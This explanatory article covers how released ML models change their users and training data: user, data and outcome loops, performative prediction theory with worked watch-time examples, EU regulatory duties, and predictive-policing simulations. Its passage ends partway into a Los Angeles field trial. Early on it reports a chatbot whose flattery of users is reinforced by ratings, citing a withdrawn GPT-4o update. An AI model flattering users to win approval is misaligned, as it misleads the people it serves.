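# Estimating an AI system's feedback effects before release

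## How a released model changes its users and its data

Developers fit a machine-learning model to a set of examples, test it on examples they held back, and release it if the results are good enough. After release, the model influences the data they collect next, because people respond to its outputs and the developers record those responses. A deployment feedback effect is a change in users, outcomes or data that a model's release causes and that later affects the model or its successors. A chatbot that makes its users worse at spelling, for example, has a feedback effect only if information about their spelling later reaches the model or a successor through inputs, ratings or training data.

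In a user loop, the model's behaviour changes what people ask it and how they rate its answers. For example, if a chatbot praises users generously, some come to enjoy the praise, bring it more of their drafts and plans, and give a thumbs-up to flattering answers. If the developer trains on those ratings, the next version will probably flatter more. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 over this kind of flattery.

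In a data loop, a model's outputs or decisions shape the data on which developers train later models. This can happen even if users' habits and tastes stay the same. For example, a video service can record clicks only on videos it showed. If its recommender ranks a documentary low, few people see it and the log contains few clicks on it, so a model trained on that log is unlikely to rank it higher.

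In an outcome loop, acting on a prediction changes the outcome the model predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, gives the example of a bank loan. A scoring model rates an applicant as having a high risk of default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The higher repayments then help cause a default, which the bank's records show as a correct prediction.

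### Where the loop enters

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed account, which treats automated decision-making as a chain of stages. A person arrives from the wider population, for example by applying for a loan. Nobody can directly observe the real characteristics that matter for the decision, such as the person's ability to repay. The bank sees only measured features, such as a credit score, and later an outcome, repayment or default. The model turns the features into a prediction, and a rule (often a threshold) turns the prediction into a decision. The features and the outcome may then join the dataset for the next round of training.

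The decision can feed back into every stage except prediction, which only applies the model to a new case. This makes five possible feedback loops, and all five can occur at once in lending.

| Loop in Pagan and colleagues | What the decision changes | In lending | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system | Groups with many rejections stop applying | User loop |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A loan alters the borrower's actual ability to repay | User loop, where the change shows in behaviour |
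| Feature | The measurements of the person | Repaying a loan raises the credit score | Data loop, or user loop if people alter the measurement on purpose |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | The bank learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent | Data loop |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Outcome loop |

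The sampling loop is easy to overlook because the data that would reveal the problem stops arriving when the affected users leave. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants, which work less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using the product, the developer receives recordings only from native speakers, and a model trained on those recordings works even worse for non-native speakers.

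The individual and feature loops are hard to tell apart in practice. A recommender that promotes political articles may change a reader's opinions, which is an individual loop. It may also increase the time the reader spends on such articles simply because the page offers them, which is a feature loop even if the reader's interests stay the same. The log can look the same in both cases. A forecaster needs to know which loop is present because a habit that depends only on what the page offers should fade once the page changes, while a changed opinion may not.

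Pagan and colleagues also identify "adversarial" loops, in which people react strategically to get a better decision. For example, a loan applicant may open several credit lines to raise their credit score without becoming more able to repay. "Adversarial" does not imply malice here. In the simpler scheme, these are user loops.

Feedback loops can combine to produce effects that none would produce alone. For example, a bank that overestimates a group's credit risk and charges its members more for loans may cause more of them to default. The higher price may also discourage members from applying, which leaves the bank with fewer records it could use to discover its mistake.

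The classification is a limited guide to newer products. It was checked against 27 papers, many of them about fairness in decisions such as lending, hiring and policing, and is claimed to be complete only for that literature. A chatbot's answer is not a yes-or-no decision about a person, and often no later event shows whether it was right. The developer has ratings and continued use instead, both of which depend on users' reactions. For chatbots, the user loop therefore has to include many effects that the five-part scheme treats separately.

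### Reinforcing and dampening feedback

Feedback is reinforcing when a change causes further change in the same direction, and dampening when it causes change in the opposite direction. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback. Pagan and colleagues point out that other writers use "negative feedback loop" to mean a harmful one, whereas in engineering, well-designed negative feedback is usually desirable.

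Two hospital models from Fybish and Susnjak show how acting on a prediction can make it come true or make it false. When the first model gives a patient a high probability of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and move to supportive care, and the patient dies. This is a self-fulfilling loop, and each such death strengthens the pattern in the data. The second model predicts whether a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital. A high score leads to follow-up care that prevents the readmission, making the prediction false.

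The second loop is harmless to the patient, but it can distort the next model if the hospital retrains on records that don't show who received the extra care. Because these patients did fairly well, the new model will give them lower scores. The follow-up then goes to other patients, and the readmissions return. Dampening feedback can oscillate like this without ever settling.

Knowing whether feedback is reinforcing or balancing does not tell a developer where the loop ends. Pagan and colleagues make the same point and prefer to ask whether the whole system converges to a stable state. Reinforcing feedback can level off when it reaches a limit, such as when a recommender already shows a video to all of its users. Their claim that reinforcing feedback guarantees instability in linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes, is too strong for loops that run in rounds. If each round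 returns half of the previous change, a first shift of 10 points grows to 15, then 17.5, and approaches 20. This loop is linear and reinforcing, but it would grow without limit only if each round returned the whole previous change or more.

A system can settle into a stable state and still have a bad result, such as the loss of most of one group of users. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users, 496 in the first group and 504 in the second, and gave the first group a higher average interest in one item. Users left if the system did not recommend the item to them, and each newcomer was more likely to belong to whichever group was then larger. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk from 504 users to 89 and stayed at that size. The figure of 89 depends on the simulation's rules, especially the rule that everyone without a recommendation leaves, so it does not predict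 what would happen on a real platform.

### Why the usual test misses it

In most evaluations before release, developers run the model on fixed data, which do not react to it. For example, they might test a new credit-scoring model on past loans, which show whether each borrower repaid at the interest rate the bank charged then. These records do not show whether the same borrower would have repaid at the rate that would result from using the new model. Adding more past loans does not help, because they all lack the same information. In performative prediction, the branch of machine learning in which the data distribution depends on the deployed model, the relevant measure is the model's error on the data that its own release produces, which do not exist before release.

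Collecting a fresh test set after launch is only a partial solution, because past decisions may already have determined who is in it. In the voice-assistant case, measured accuracy could rise after release because the people the product served worst had stopped using it.

A shift in the data does not prove feedback. Fybish and Susnjak separate shifts that a model causes from shifts that would have happened anyway. For example, a triage model may change which patients arrive at a hospital and when, but the hospital's patients grow older whatever software it runs. Estimating feedback therefore requires comparing what happens with the release to what would happen without it, and no developer observes both for the same people. Estimation is harder still because the effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for a while.

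This is the central difficulty of the subject. The effect appears only after release, and the decision to release comes before it.

To help with the release decision, an estimate has to give the direction of the effect, such as whether the next version will flatter users more or less. It also has to give the size, because a feedback loop that moves ratings by a tenth of a percent may not be worth delaying a product for. It should include the speed, which determines whether anyone can intervene in time. Thumbs-up ratings arrive within minutes, while a loan may take years to default, and feedback through training data affects the model only when the developer trains again. A six-week trial of a lending model may therefore not include one complete round. Finally, the estimate should say whether the effect keeps growing or settles, and at what level. An effect that starts small but grows every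 round can be a greater risk than one that starts larger and settles, but a short trial will make it look safer.

Developers can estimate a system's feedback effects in several ways. They can argue from an analogue, an earlier system with a similar feedback mechanism and a known history. In replay, they run the new model on inputs recorded while people used an earlier model. In an agent-based simulation, many simulated individuals interact with the system over repeated rounds according to stated rules. Developers can also replace those rules with simulated users, which are language models prompted or trained to act like people using the product. In trial retraining, they preview future rounds by training successors on data that the new model has helped to produce. In a staged rollout, they release the system to a small share of users and increase that share in steps if measurements stay acceptable.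 They often combine this with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. For slow changes, analysts extrapolate from short experiments or keep a holdout group on the old version long after everyone else has moved. A staged rollout is already a release, so some people are exposed to the effects before the developer can measure them.

### Who has to look

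The EU's AI Act requires some companies to consider these effects. Most of its demands apply to "high-risk" systems, and Article 15(4), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers those that continue to learn after release. Providers must build these systems to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or to reduce it as far as possible. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable mitigation measures.

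The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it without changing the wording of Article 15(4). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists the fields covered, among them employment, education and access to essential services, which includes credit scoring. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

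The wording leaves gaps. An ordinary chatbot or video recommender is not high-risk under the Act. A developer who freezes each version and trains the next one on its logs could also argue that the released system does not "continue to learn", although the data loop is the same. The Act exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, but the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still excludes testing in real-world conditions from that exemption. The exemption therefore covers tests on a simulated bank but not a trial on real applicants.

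Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the Digital Services Act, already requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The article does not mention feedback loops, but it covers risks from how people use a service as well as from its design, so a user loop that harmed minors or distorted elections should fall within it.

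Twenty-eight services now have these duties, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined them on 31 August 2026 as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot to do so. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets January 2027 as the deadline for compliance.

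It is not settled how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its user base there, and that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. Chat matters most for feedback effects because people mostly form habits and rate answers there. The designation also triggers the Act's data access rules, which let vetted outside researchers request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures are adequate. The researchers could then compare what the company expected with what its users did.

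## How to express a feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a video service trains a model to predict how many minutes people will watch a video. Before release, people watch for 10 minutes on average, so the model predicts 10. The service then places videos with high predictions more prominently on the page, and people watch them for longer. If each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing, the average after release is 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 minutes. The model's prediction, which matched the average before release, is now 5 minutes too low. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses watch time as an example of this kind of loop.

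More generally, the average outcome after release is a + b × the prediction, where a is the average without the model's influence (10 minutes). The loop strength, b, is how much the average outcome in the next round's data changes for each unit of change in the prediction.

This formula is a simple case of a distribution map, the basic object of performative prediction. A distribution map gives the data that would arise from releasing each possible model. Theorists write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the video example, θ is a single number, the prediction, and changing it shifts only the average watch time. A map for a lending model would also cover changes in who applies and what their credit files contain. Anyone who relies on a fixed-data test assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

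### Where retraining leads

Developers usually respond to a shift in the data by retraining on newer records. When the video service retrains, it predicts 15, which raises the average to 17.5, and further rounds bring the average closer to 20. A prediction of 20 produces an average of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining no longer changes the prediction. A model that predicts 20 is performatively stable, which means that no other model would do better on the data that this model's release produces.

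The resting value is the x that solves x = a + bx, which is a/(1 − b). The table shows average watch time in minutes when a is 10, the first prediction is 10, and the service retrains before each release.

| Loop strength b | After 1 release | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | Resting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 24.4 | 29.5 | 45.7 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 27.1 | 34.4 | 68.6 | 100 |
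| 1.1 | 21 | 33.1 | 46.4 | 185.3 | None; grows without limit |

After one release, loops of strength 0.8 and 0.9 differ by only one minute, which a noisy experiment could easily miss, but in the long run they differ by 50 minutes. The long-run gap is large because calculating the resting value means dividing by 1 − b, which is close to zero when the loop is strong. If a developer estimates b as 0.5 and could be off by 0.05 in either direction, the true resting value is between 18.2 and 22.2 minutes. The same error around an estimate of 0.9 gives a range of 66.7 to 200 minutes. A small error in estimating a strong loop can therefore cause a very large error in the long-run forecast, especially if the estimate is too low.

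Strong loops also settle slowly. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the resting value by b, so a loop of strength 0.9 is still more than 30 minutes short of that value after ten releases.

When b is negative, the feedback is dampening. Traffic forecasts work this way, because drivers fill the road the forecast shows as empty. With a = 10 and b = −0.5, a first prediction of 10 leads to 5, then 7.5, then 6.25, and the values settle near 6.7. With b = −1, they swing between 0 and 10 forever.

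Even with b above 1, the real average would level off at some point, because people can't spend 185 minutes watching an hour-long video once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount a relevant argument in *Performative Prediction*, which the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, published in 1954. If outcomes stay within fixed bounds and respond to the prediction without jumps, at least one prediction will come true if announced. On a square graph of outcomes against predictions, an unbroken curve from the left side to the right must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal. This proves that a resting value exists, but retraining may not reach it.

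### When retraining settles

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the modern framework and a theorem that extends the condition "b below 1" to models with many parameters. The theorem uses three quantities.

Sensitivity, written ε, measures how much the data change when the model changes. If developers change the model's parameters by some amount, the data move by at most ε times that amount. This movement is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new data, roughly how far data points would have to move on average to turn one set into the other.

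Smoothness, written β, limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Strong convexity, written γ, describes how steeply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. The more steeply the loss curves, the less a given change in its slope moves that lowest point.

The theorem guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. In one trip around the loop, changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε. That changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the best-fitting model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before, and the changes shrink toward zero. In the video example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal and ε is the size of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

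Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the guarantee fails if any of the three assumptions is missing. The limit on sensitivity is the easiest to doubt. *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (Jessica, 2021), a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of people who supervise a model's decisions. If a small update makes a few predictions look odd, they may stop trusting the model and make all the decisions themselves. A tiny change in the parameters would then cause a large change in the data.

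Newer results don't need this assumption. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers algorithms that update the model as data arrive. Such an algorithm converges to stability under any distribution map if its average loss eventually falls to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) treats convex losses and also allows maps with jumps. Its method releases few models, since a release often costs far more than collecting data. These guarantees are useful to someone already running a loop, but they don't give the level at which it will settle, which a developer needs to know before launch.

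Developers can also stabilize a loop that is too strong by penalizing large predictions, a standard technique called regularization. Hardt shows that this makes retraining converge even when b is above 1, but the predictions become less accurate. With a = 10, b = 1.1 and a penalty of 0.5, predictions settle at 25 minutes while people watch for 37.5. Hardt notes that the ranking of videos can still be right even though the absolute numbers are wrong, so quality eventually decides the order despite the model's much larger influence.

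That holds if the loop is equally strong for every video. If its strength varies, the order can change. A video with a = 12 and b = 0.5 rests at 24 minutes, while a less appealing one with a = 10 and b = 0.8 rests at 50.

### A stable model can be a bad one

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own release produces. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. In the video example, the prediction of 20 is both stable and optimal because it matches the average it causes, but in other cases the stable and optimal models can differ.

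*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining leads to the worst model available. The formula can be read as a shop choosing how much to advertise. Advertising at level θ costs θ²/2 and earns θ times demand, and advertising creates demand equal to 0.75θ. If the shop takes current demand as given, its best choice is to set advertising equal to demand. Starting from a level of 1, it sees demand of 0.75 and cuts advertising to 0.75, then to 0.56, and so on towards zero. Its profit is 0.25θ², so each adjustment, which stands for one retraining, lowers its profit. The convergence theorem applies because the sensitivity, 0.75, is below γ/β, which is 1 here, but retraining converges to the level with the lowest profit. In this example, that happens whenever the sensitivity lies between half of γ/β and γ/β.

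Accurate predictions after release do not prove that a model is good. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that predictions can match the outcomes they cause and still explain none of the variation between people. Suppose that each person's chance of finishing a course becomes whatever chance the school announces. If the school announces 50% for everyone, half of them finish, and the forecast looks perfectly calibrated. But it does not distinguish the people who will finish from those who won't, and its average squared error of 0.25 is the highest possible in this setting. Announcing 100% would reduce the error to zero.

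### What a fixed-data test leaves out

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into the new model's loss on today's data and the change in that loss when the release shifts the data.

For the video service, a model that predicts 10 matches today's average of 10, so its squared error is 0. After its release the average rises to 15, and the error becomes 25. A model that predicts 20 has a squared error of 100 on today's average, but its release raises the average to 20, and the error falls to 0. These figures leave out differences between individual viewers, which add the same amount to each. A fixed-data test measures only the error on today's data, so the model that predicts 10 would score better.

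Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the loss on today's data "learning" and reducing it by shifting the data "steering". A platform can improve its accuracy by steering its users towards behaviour that is easier to predict, so a low performative risk isn't evidence that those users are better off.

*Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves for a simple linear model of a financial market that historical data alone cannot reveal the part due to the shift. If nobody acted on the forecasts while the data were being recorded, every loop strength fits the data equally well. Similarly, a log with an average of 10 minutes is equally consistent with b = 0.5 and b = 0.9. Measuring the effect of the model's actions requires variation in those actions. Schmitt shows that randomizing them is enough to estimate short-run linear feedback. Logs can sometimes be used instead if earlier models acted differently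 in similar cases.

Schmitt also shows that feedback can reverse a ranking of models. In his example, one model forecasts a price movement as strongly as the historical data justify, and a cautious model forecasts a quarter as much. Traders act on the forecasts, and their trades push the price against them. On historical data, the full-strength model has an average squared error of 0.25, against 0.81 for the cautious one. The full-strength model's lead shrinks as adoption rises and disappears at an adoption intensity of about 0.44, where the size of the trades is 44% of the forecast. At an intensity of 1, the full-strength model's error is 2.07 and the cautious model's is 0.42.

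The 44% depends on the strength of the price response that Schmitt chose, and he presents the example as an illustration rather than a model of any real market. But the reversal doesn't require unusual assumptions, because it arises from the bolder model causing larger trades and so disturbing its own target more. Schmitt also gives a bound showing that a model's historical score is a fair guide to its score after release if its actions barely affect outcomes. The size of the feedback problem depends on how much money or traffic the model controls, so a simple model with a large market share can have a bigger problem than a complex one that few people use.

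### Reading the loop strength from successive models

If nothing else has changed, a developer who has retrained twice can calculate the loop strength, b, as Hardt does, by dividing the latest change in the model by the change before it. The video service's predictions went from 10 to 15 to 17.5, so b is 2.5/5 = 0.5. The service can then work out that a is 10, skip the remaining rounds of retraining, and set its prediction to 20.

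This calculation gives the wrong answer when the world is also changing for other reasons. If people's interest in the videos rises by one minute between the two releases, regardless of what the service does, the predictions become 10, 15 and 18.5. The same calculation then gives b = 0.7 and a resting value of 26.7. If interest rises no further, the correct resting value is 22.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) builds such outside changes into the theory by treating each round's data as a mixture, in which one share responds to the model and the rest does not. The unresponsive share weakens the loop. If b is 0.9 but half of the viewing records come from people whom the model cannot affect, and who watch for 10 minutes on average, the effective loop strength is 0.45 and the resting value falls from 100 to 18.2. Releasing the model to a small share of users weakens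 the loop in a similar way. Retraining therefore converges under looser conditions than in the original theorem. If the unresponsive share changes quickly, however, each retrained model is fitted to data that is already out of date.

### Where the theory is too simple

The basic form of the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it, and doesn't specify how long people take to respond. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in navigation software, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a new scoring model works.

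The survey describes an extension by Brown and colleagues that adds memory by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next data depend on both the current model and the previous data. In a simple version, only some people respond in each period and the rest behave as before. If b is 0.9 and a fifth of viewers respond per period, the first release raises average watch time from 10 to 11.8 minutes rather than to 19. A developer who mistook 11.8 for the full response would estimate b at 0.18 and forecast a resting value of 12.2. With retraining every period, average watch time would instead approach 100 minutes, closing only 2% of the remaining gap each period.

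The basic theory also assumes a single model. Banks share customers and video services share viewers, so one company's release changes another's data. Suppose two services each retrain on a common average, in minutes, of 10 + 0.6 × the first service's prediction + 0.6 × the second's. Either service alone would settle at 25 minutes. Together they have a combined loop strength of 1.2, so the average keeps growing. A developer that tested only its own model would miss this growth. Kehrenberg and colleagues review several versions of the problem that involve many deployers, and find that some versions converge while others behave chaotically.

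In practice, developers rarely know the distribution map. Each release reveals only one point on it, at considerable cost, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real map. Most experiments in the field take an ordinary dataset and add an invented rule for how people react. A developer can instead fit a map to observations, but the estimate will be noisy if there are too few of them. More data can fix that, but not the error that comes from assuming the wrong form, such as a straight line where the real response levels off.

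The convergence theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, because their loss is generally not convex in the parameters. It also measures a change in the model by how much its parameters change, and users never see the parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version by Mofakhami and colleagues that instead measures changes in the model's outputs and has a convexity condition that neural networks can meet much more easily.

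A chatbot developer must first choose a number to track, such as the share of answers that flatter the user. The loop strength is how many percentage points that share rises in the next version for each point it rises in the current one.

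## What predictive policing showed

Developers can use an earlier system as evidence about a new one only if the two share a mechanism, but they don't need to be similar products. For example, a video recommender and a program that plans police patrols can both learn from records that their own choices helped to create. Two patrol-planning programs that look identical can behave differently because one learns from arrests and the other from residents' calls.

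The developer should list what the two systems share and how they differ, since a single difference can change the size of an effect or reverse it. The developer should also check whether researchers observed the earlier effect in the field or only simulated it. An effect observed in the field was strong enough to appear despite other influences. If the effect was only simulated, it follows from the researchers' assumptions, and the developer has to ask whether those assumptions hold.

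Policing software is a standard example of a data loop, but the evidence about it is more mixed than its reputation suggests. Much of the research concerns PredPol, a program from one of the largest American vendors. It divides a city into small boxes and predicts a crime rate for each. The predicted rate is a baseline plus a temporary boost after every recorded crime, an idea borrowed from models of earthquake aftershocks. The formula is μ + Σ θω·e^(−ωt), where μ is the box's baseline and the sum runs over its earlier recorded crimes. For each crime, t is the time since it happened, θ is the number of further crimes it is expected to set off, and ω is how quickly the boost fades. Officers patrol the boxes with the highest rates. If their patrols add crimes to the record, the program will tend to send them back to the same boxes.

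### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys can estimate drug use without relying on police records. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a 2011 national survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

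Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups.

That disparity came from bias already in the historical records, not from feedback, because the algorithm's predictions could not change those records. Lum and Isaac studied feedback in a separate simulation. Wherever the algorithm sent patrols, they raised the number of observed crimes by 20% and added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm became increasingly confident that most crime was in the places it had already targeted. The 20% was an assumption; nobody had measured how many extra crimes such patrols find.

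PredPol defended its product by saying that it uses no data on drug offences or arrests, according to Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, the human rights group where she worked. She argued that every kind of police data reflects how thoroughly crime is documented in each place, and that even representative records would become skewed if patrols found additional crime where the algorithm sent them.

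Her reply is right about the mechanism but doesn't establish the size of the effect. Drug possession rarely has a victim who will call the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers look. Most burglaries do have a victim, and patrols may add little to what residents already report. A simulation of drug crime is therefore a poor guide to how strong the feedback loop would be in a product that predicts burglary.

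### An urn model of patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) reduces the problem to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of colours is the department's estimate of where crime happens, and it also sets the chance that the officer patrols each area.

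Suppose first that a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either area. If 70% of the balls are red, the officer spends 70% of days in A and makes about 70% of discoveries there. The new records match the old estimate, even though the areas are identical. As in the worked examples above, we can describe this with a loop strength, which here is exactly 1 because each extra percentage point of patrols in an area adds one percentage point to its share of new records, so nothing pulls the estimate back towards 50%.

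The share of red balls still settles, but at a random level, so more patrols never reveal that the areas are the same. That level follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the department starts with one record from each area, A's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If it starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B, A's final share will probably be within about five points of 60%.

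Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the officer divides the days equally, A supplies 10 of every 21 discoveries, or 47.6%. That lowers A's share of the balls, and so its share of later patrols and discoveries. As long as both areas are patrolled, A's share of new discoveries is slightly below its share of patrols, so the decline stops only when A gets no patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols end up in B with probability 1. By their definition, a fair allocation would give A 47.6% of patrols, matching its share of crime.

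The proof concerns the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. In this urn, A's records grow roughly as B's records raised to the power 10/11. If both areas start with 100, A still gets a third of the patrols when B has about 205,000 records and A about 102,000. No department would find that many crimes with one officer. Patrols shift to B much faster when the gap in crime rates is wider or when the program discards old records, because each new batch then makes up more of the total. To imitate PredPol, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a probability of 1% per round. In a simulation with crime rates estimated for two Oakland regions, the busier region ended up with all the patrols, although its correct share was 56.7%.

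### What residents' reports change

Real police departments also hear about crime from residents, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn with weight w, and give crimes discovered by officers weight 1 − w. They assume that residents report crimes in proportion to the true crime rates.

Patrols stop shifting when A's share of new records equals its share of patrols. Solving for that share, x, gives

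x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − κs]

where s is A's true share of crime. The quantity κ compares the total weight of reports with the weighted difference in discoveries: it is w times the sum of the two crime rates, divided by (1 − w) times the difference between them. With rates of 10% and 11% and reports carrying half the weight, κ is (0.5 × 0.21)/(0.5 × 0.01) = 21. Since s is 0.476, x comes to 0.464. At a weight of 5%, κ falls to about 1.1 and x to 0.290.

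| Weight of residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Reports remove the distortion completely only if they get all the weight, but in this case a modest amount of independent data removes most of it. The same weight is less effective when the areas differ more. If the rates are 10% and 20% and reports get half the weight, A has 33% of the crime but gets 27% of the patrols.

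Ensign and colleagues also show how to correct counts of discovered crime for patrol frequency. If officers go to A on 90% of days and B on the other 10%, discoveries in A will outnumber those in B by nine to one even when the areas are identical. The correction is to discard each discovered crime from A with probability 0.9 and each one from B with probability 0.1. Each area's remaining count is then proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 × its crime rate, so the difference in patrols no longer affects the comparison. Survey statisticians get the same result without discarding records, by weighting each one in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the sample.

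The correction works on the inputs, so a department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. In 300 simulated one-year runs with PredPol's algorithm and two Oakland regions, the uncorrected predictions varied widely and did not settle at the correct ratio. The corrected predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio. The method requires every area to have a known, nonzero chance of being patrolled. If a program always picks the highest-ranked areas, the others have no chance of a directed patrol, and weighting can't recover crimes that nobody had a chance to discover.

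It also doesn't correct for crimes that residents don't report. Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when people in some districts report crime less often than people in others. In a survey from Bogotá, Colombia, the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts. The researchers used this survey to simulate six years of crimes, removed the unreported ones, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day, the model chose 50 one-kilometre squares as hot spots.

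Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported crimes, received only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where 28% did, received 126.1%. A square in another low-reporting district needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy for the model to flag it. Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often still picked the wrong squares because underreporting had removed crimes from the data unevenly within districts.

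This simulation has no feedback loop, because its patrols didn't affect crime or reporting. It shows that excluding arrests, as PredPol did, doesn't make the remaining data accurate. The errors also didn't follow the pattern many critics would expect, since Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts.

### A less regular loop in Baltimore

A feedback loop has little room to change direction in a model with two areas and fixed crime rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's actual crime records and simulated 300 days of patrols. It compared PredPol with conventional hot-spot maps, which show where crime has been dense over either the past month or about a year. It tested each method in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether the data included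 residents' reports.

With PredPol, policing became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight settings. It did so in six settings with the one-month maps and in three with the longer maps. The gap between Black and white neighbourhoods changed less consistently. Under PredPol it widened in six settings when the researchers compared each area's share of police with its share of crime, but in only four when they compared police shares alone.

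Over the 300 simulated days, PredPol was the most accurate method on average and the fairest in most settings. Its bias started lower but grew faster on most measures. Semsar and colleagues did not run the simulation long enough to establish whether the ranking would reverse.

The direction of the shift also depended on the data. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its predictions shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. In some cases a gap between groups shrank because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, and it might have reopened in the opposite direction. Semsar and colleagues conclude that amplification can subside and then resume as the underlying pattern of crime changes.

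The results differ from the urn model's partly because of how officers find crimes. In the urn model, doubling the patrols in an area doubles the discoveries. Each officer in the Baltimore simulation has a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so one officer detects half of the crimes, four detect 94%, and a fifth adds only three percentage points. The feedback loop therefore weakens as patrols concentrate, because few crimes are left to discover. The more realistic assumption probably depends on the type of crime, and neither simulation includes deterrence by patrols.

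### Evidence from working police departments

The best-known field test is a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the arrests. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time to spare. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst picked them on the other days. The officers did not know who or what had picked them.

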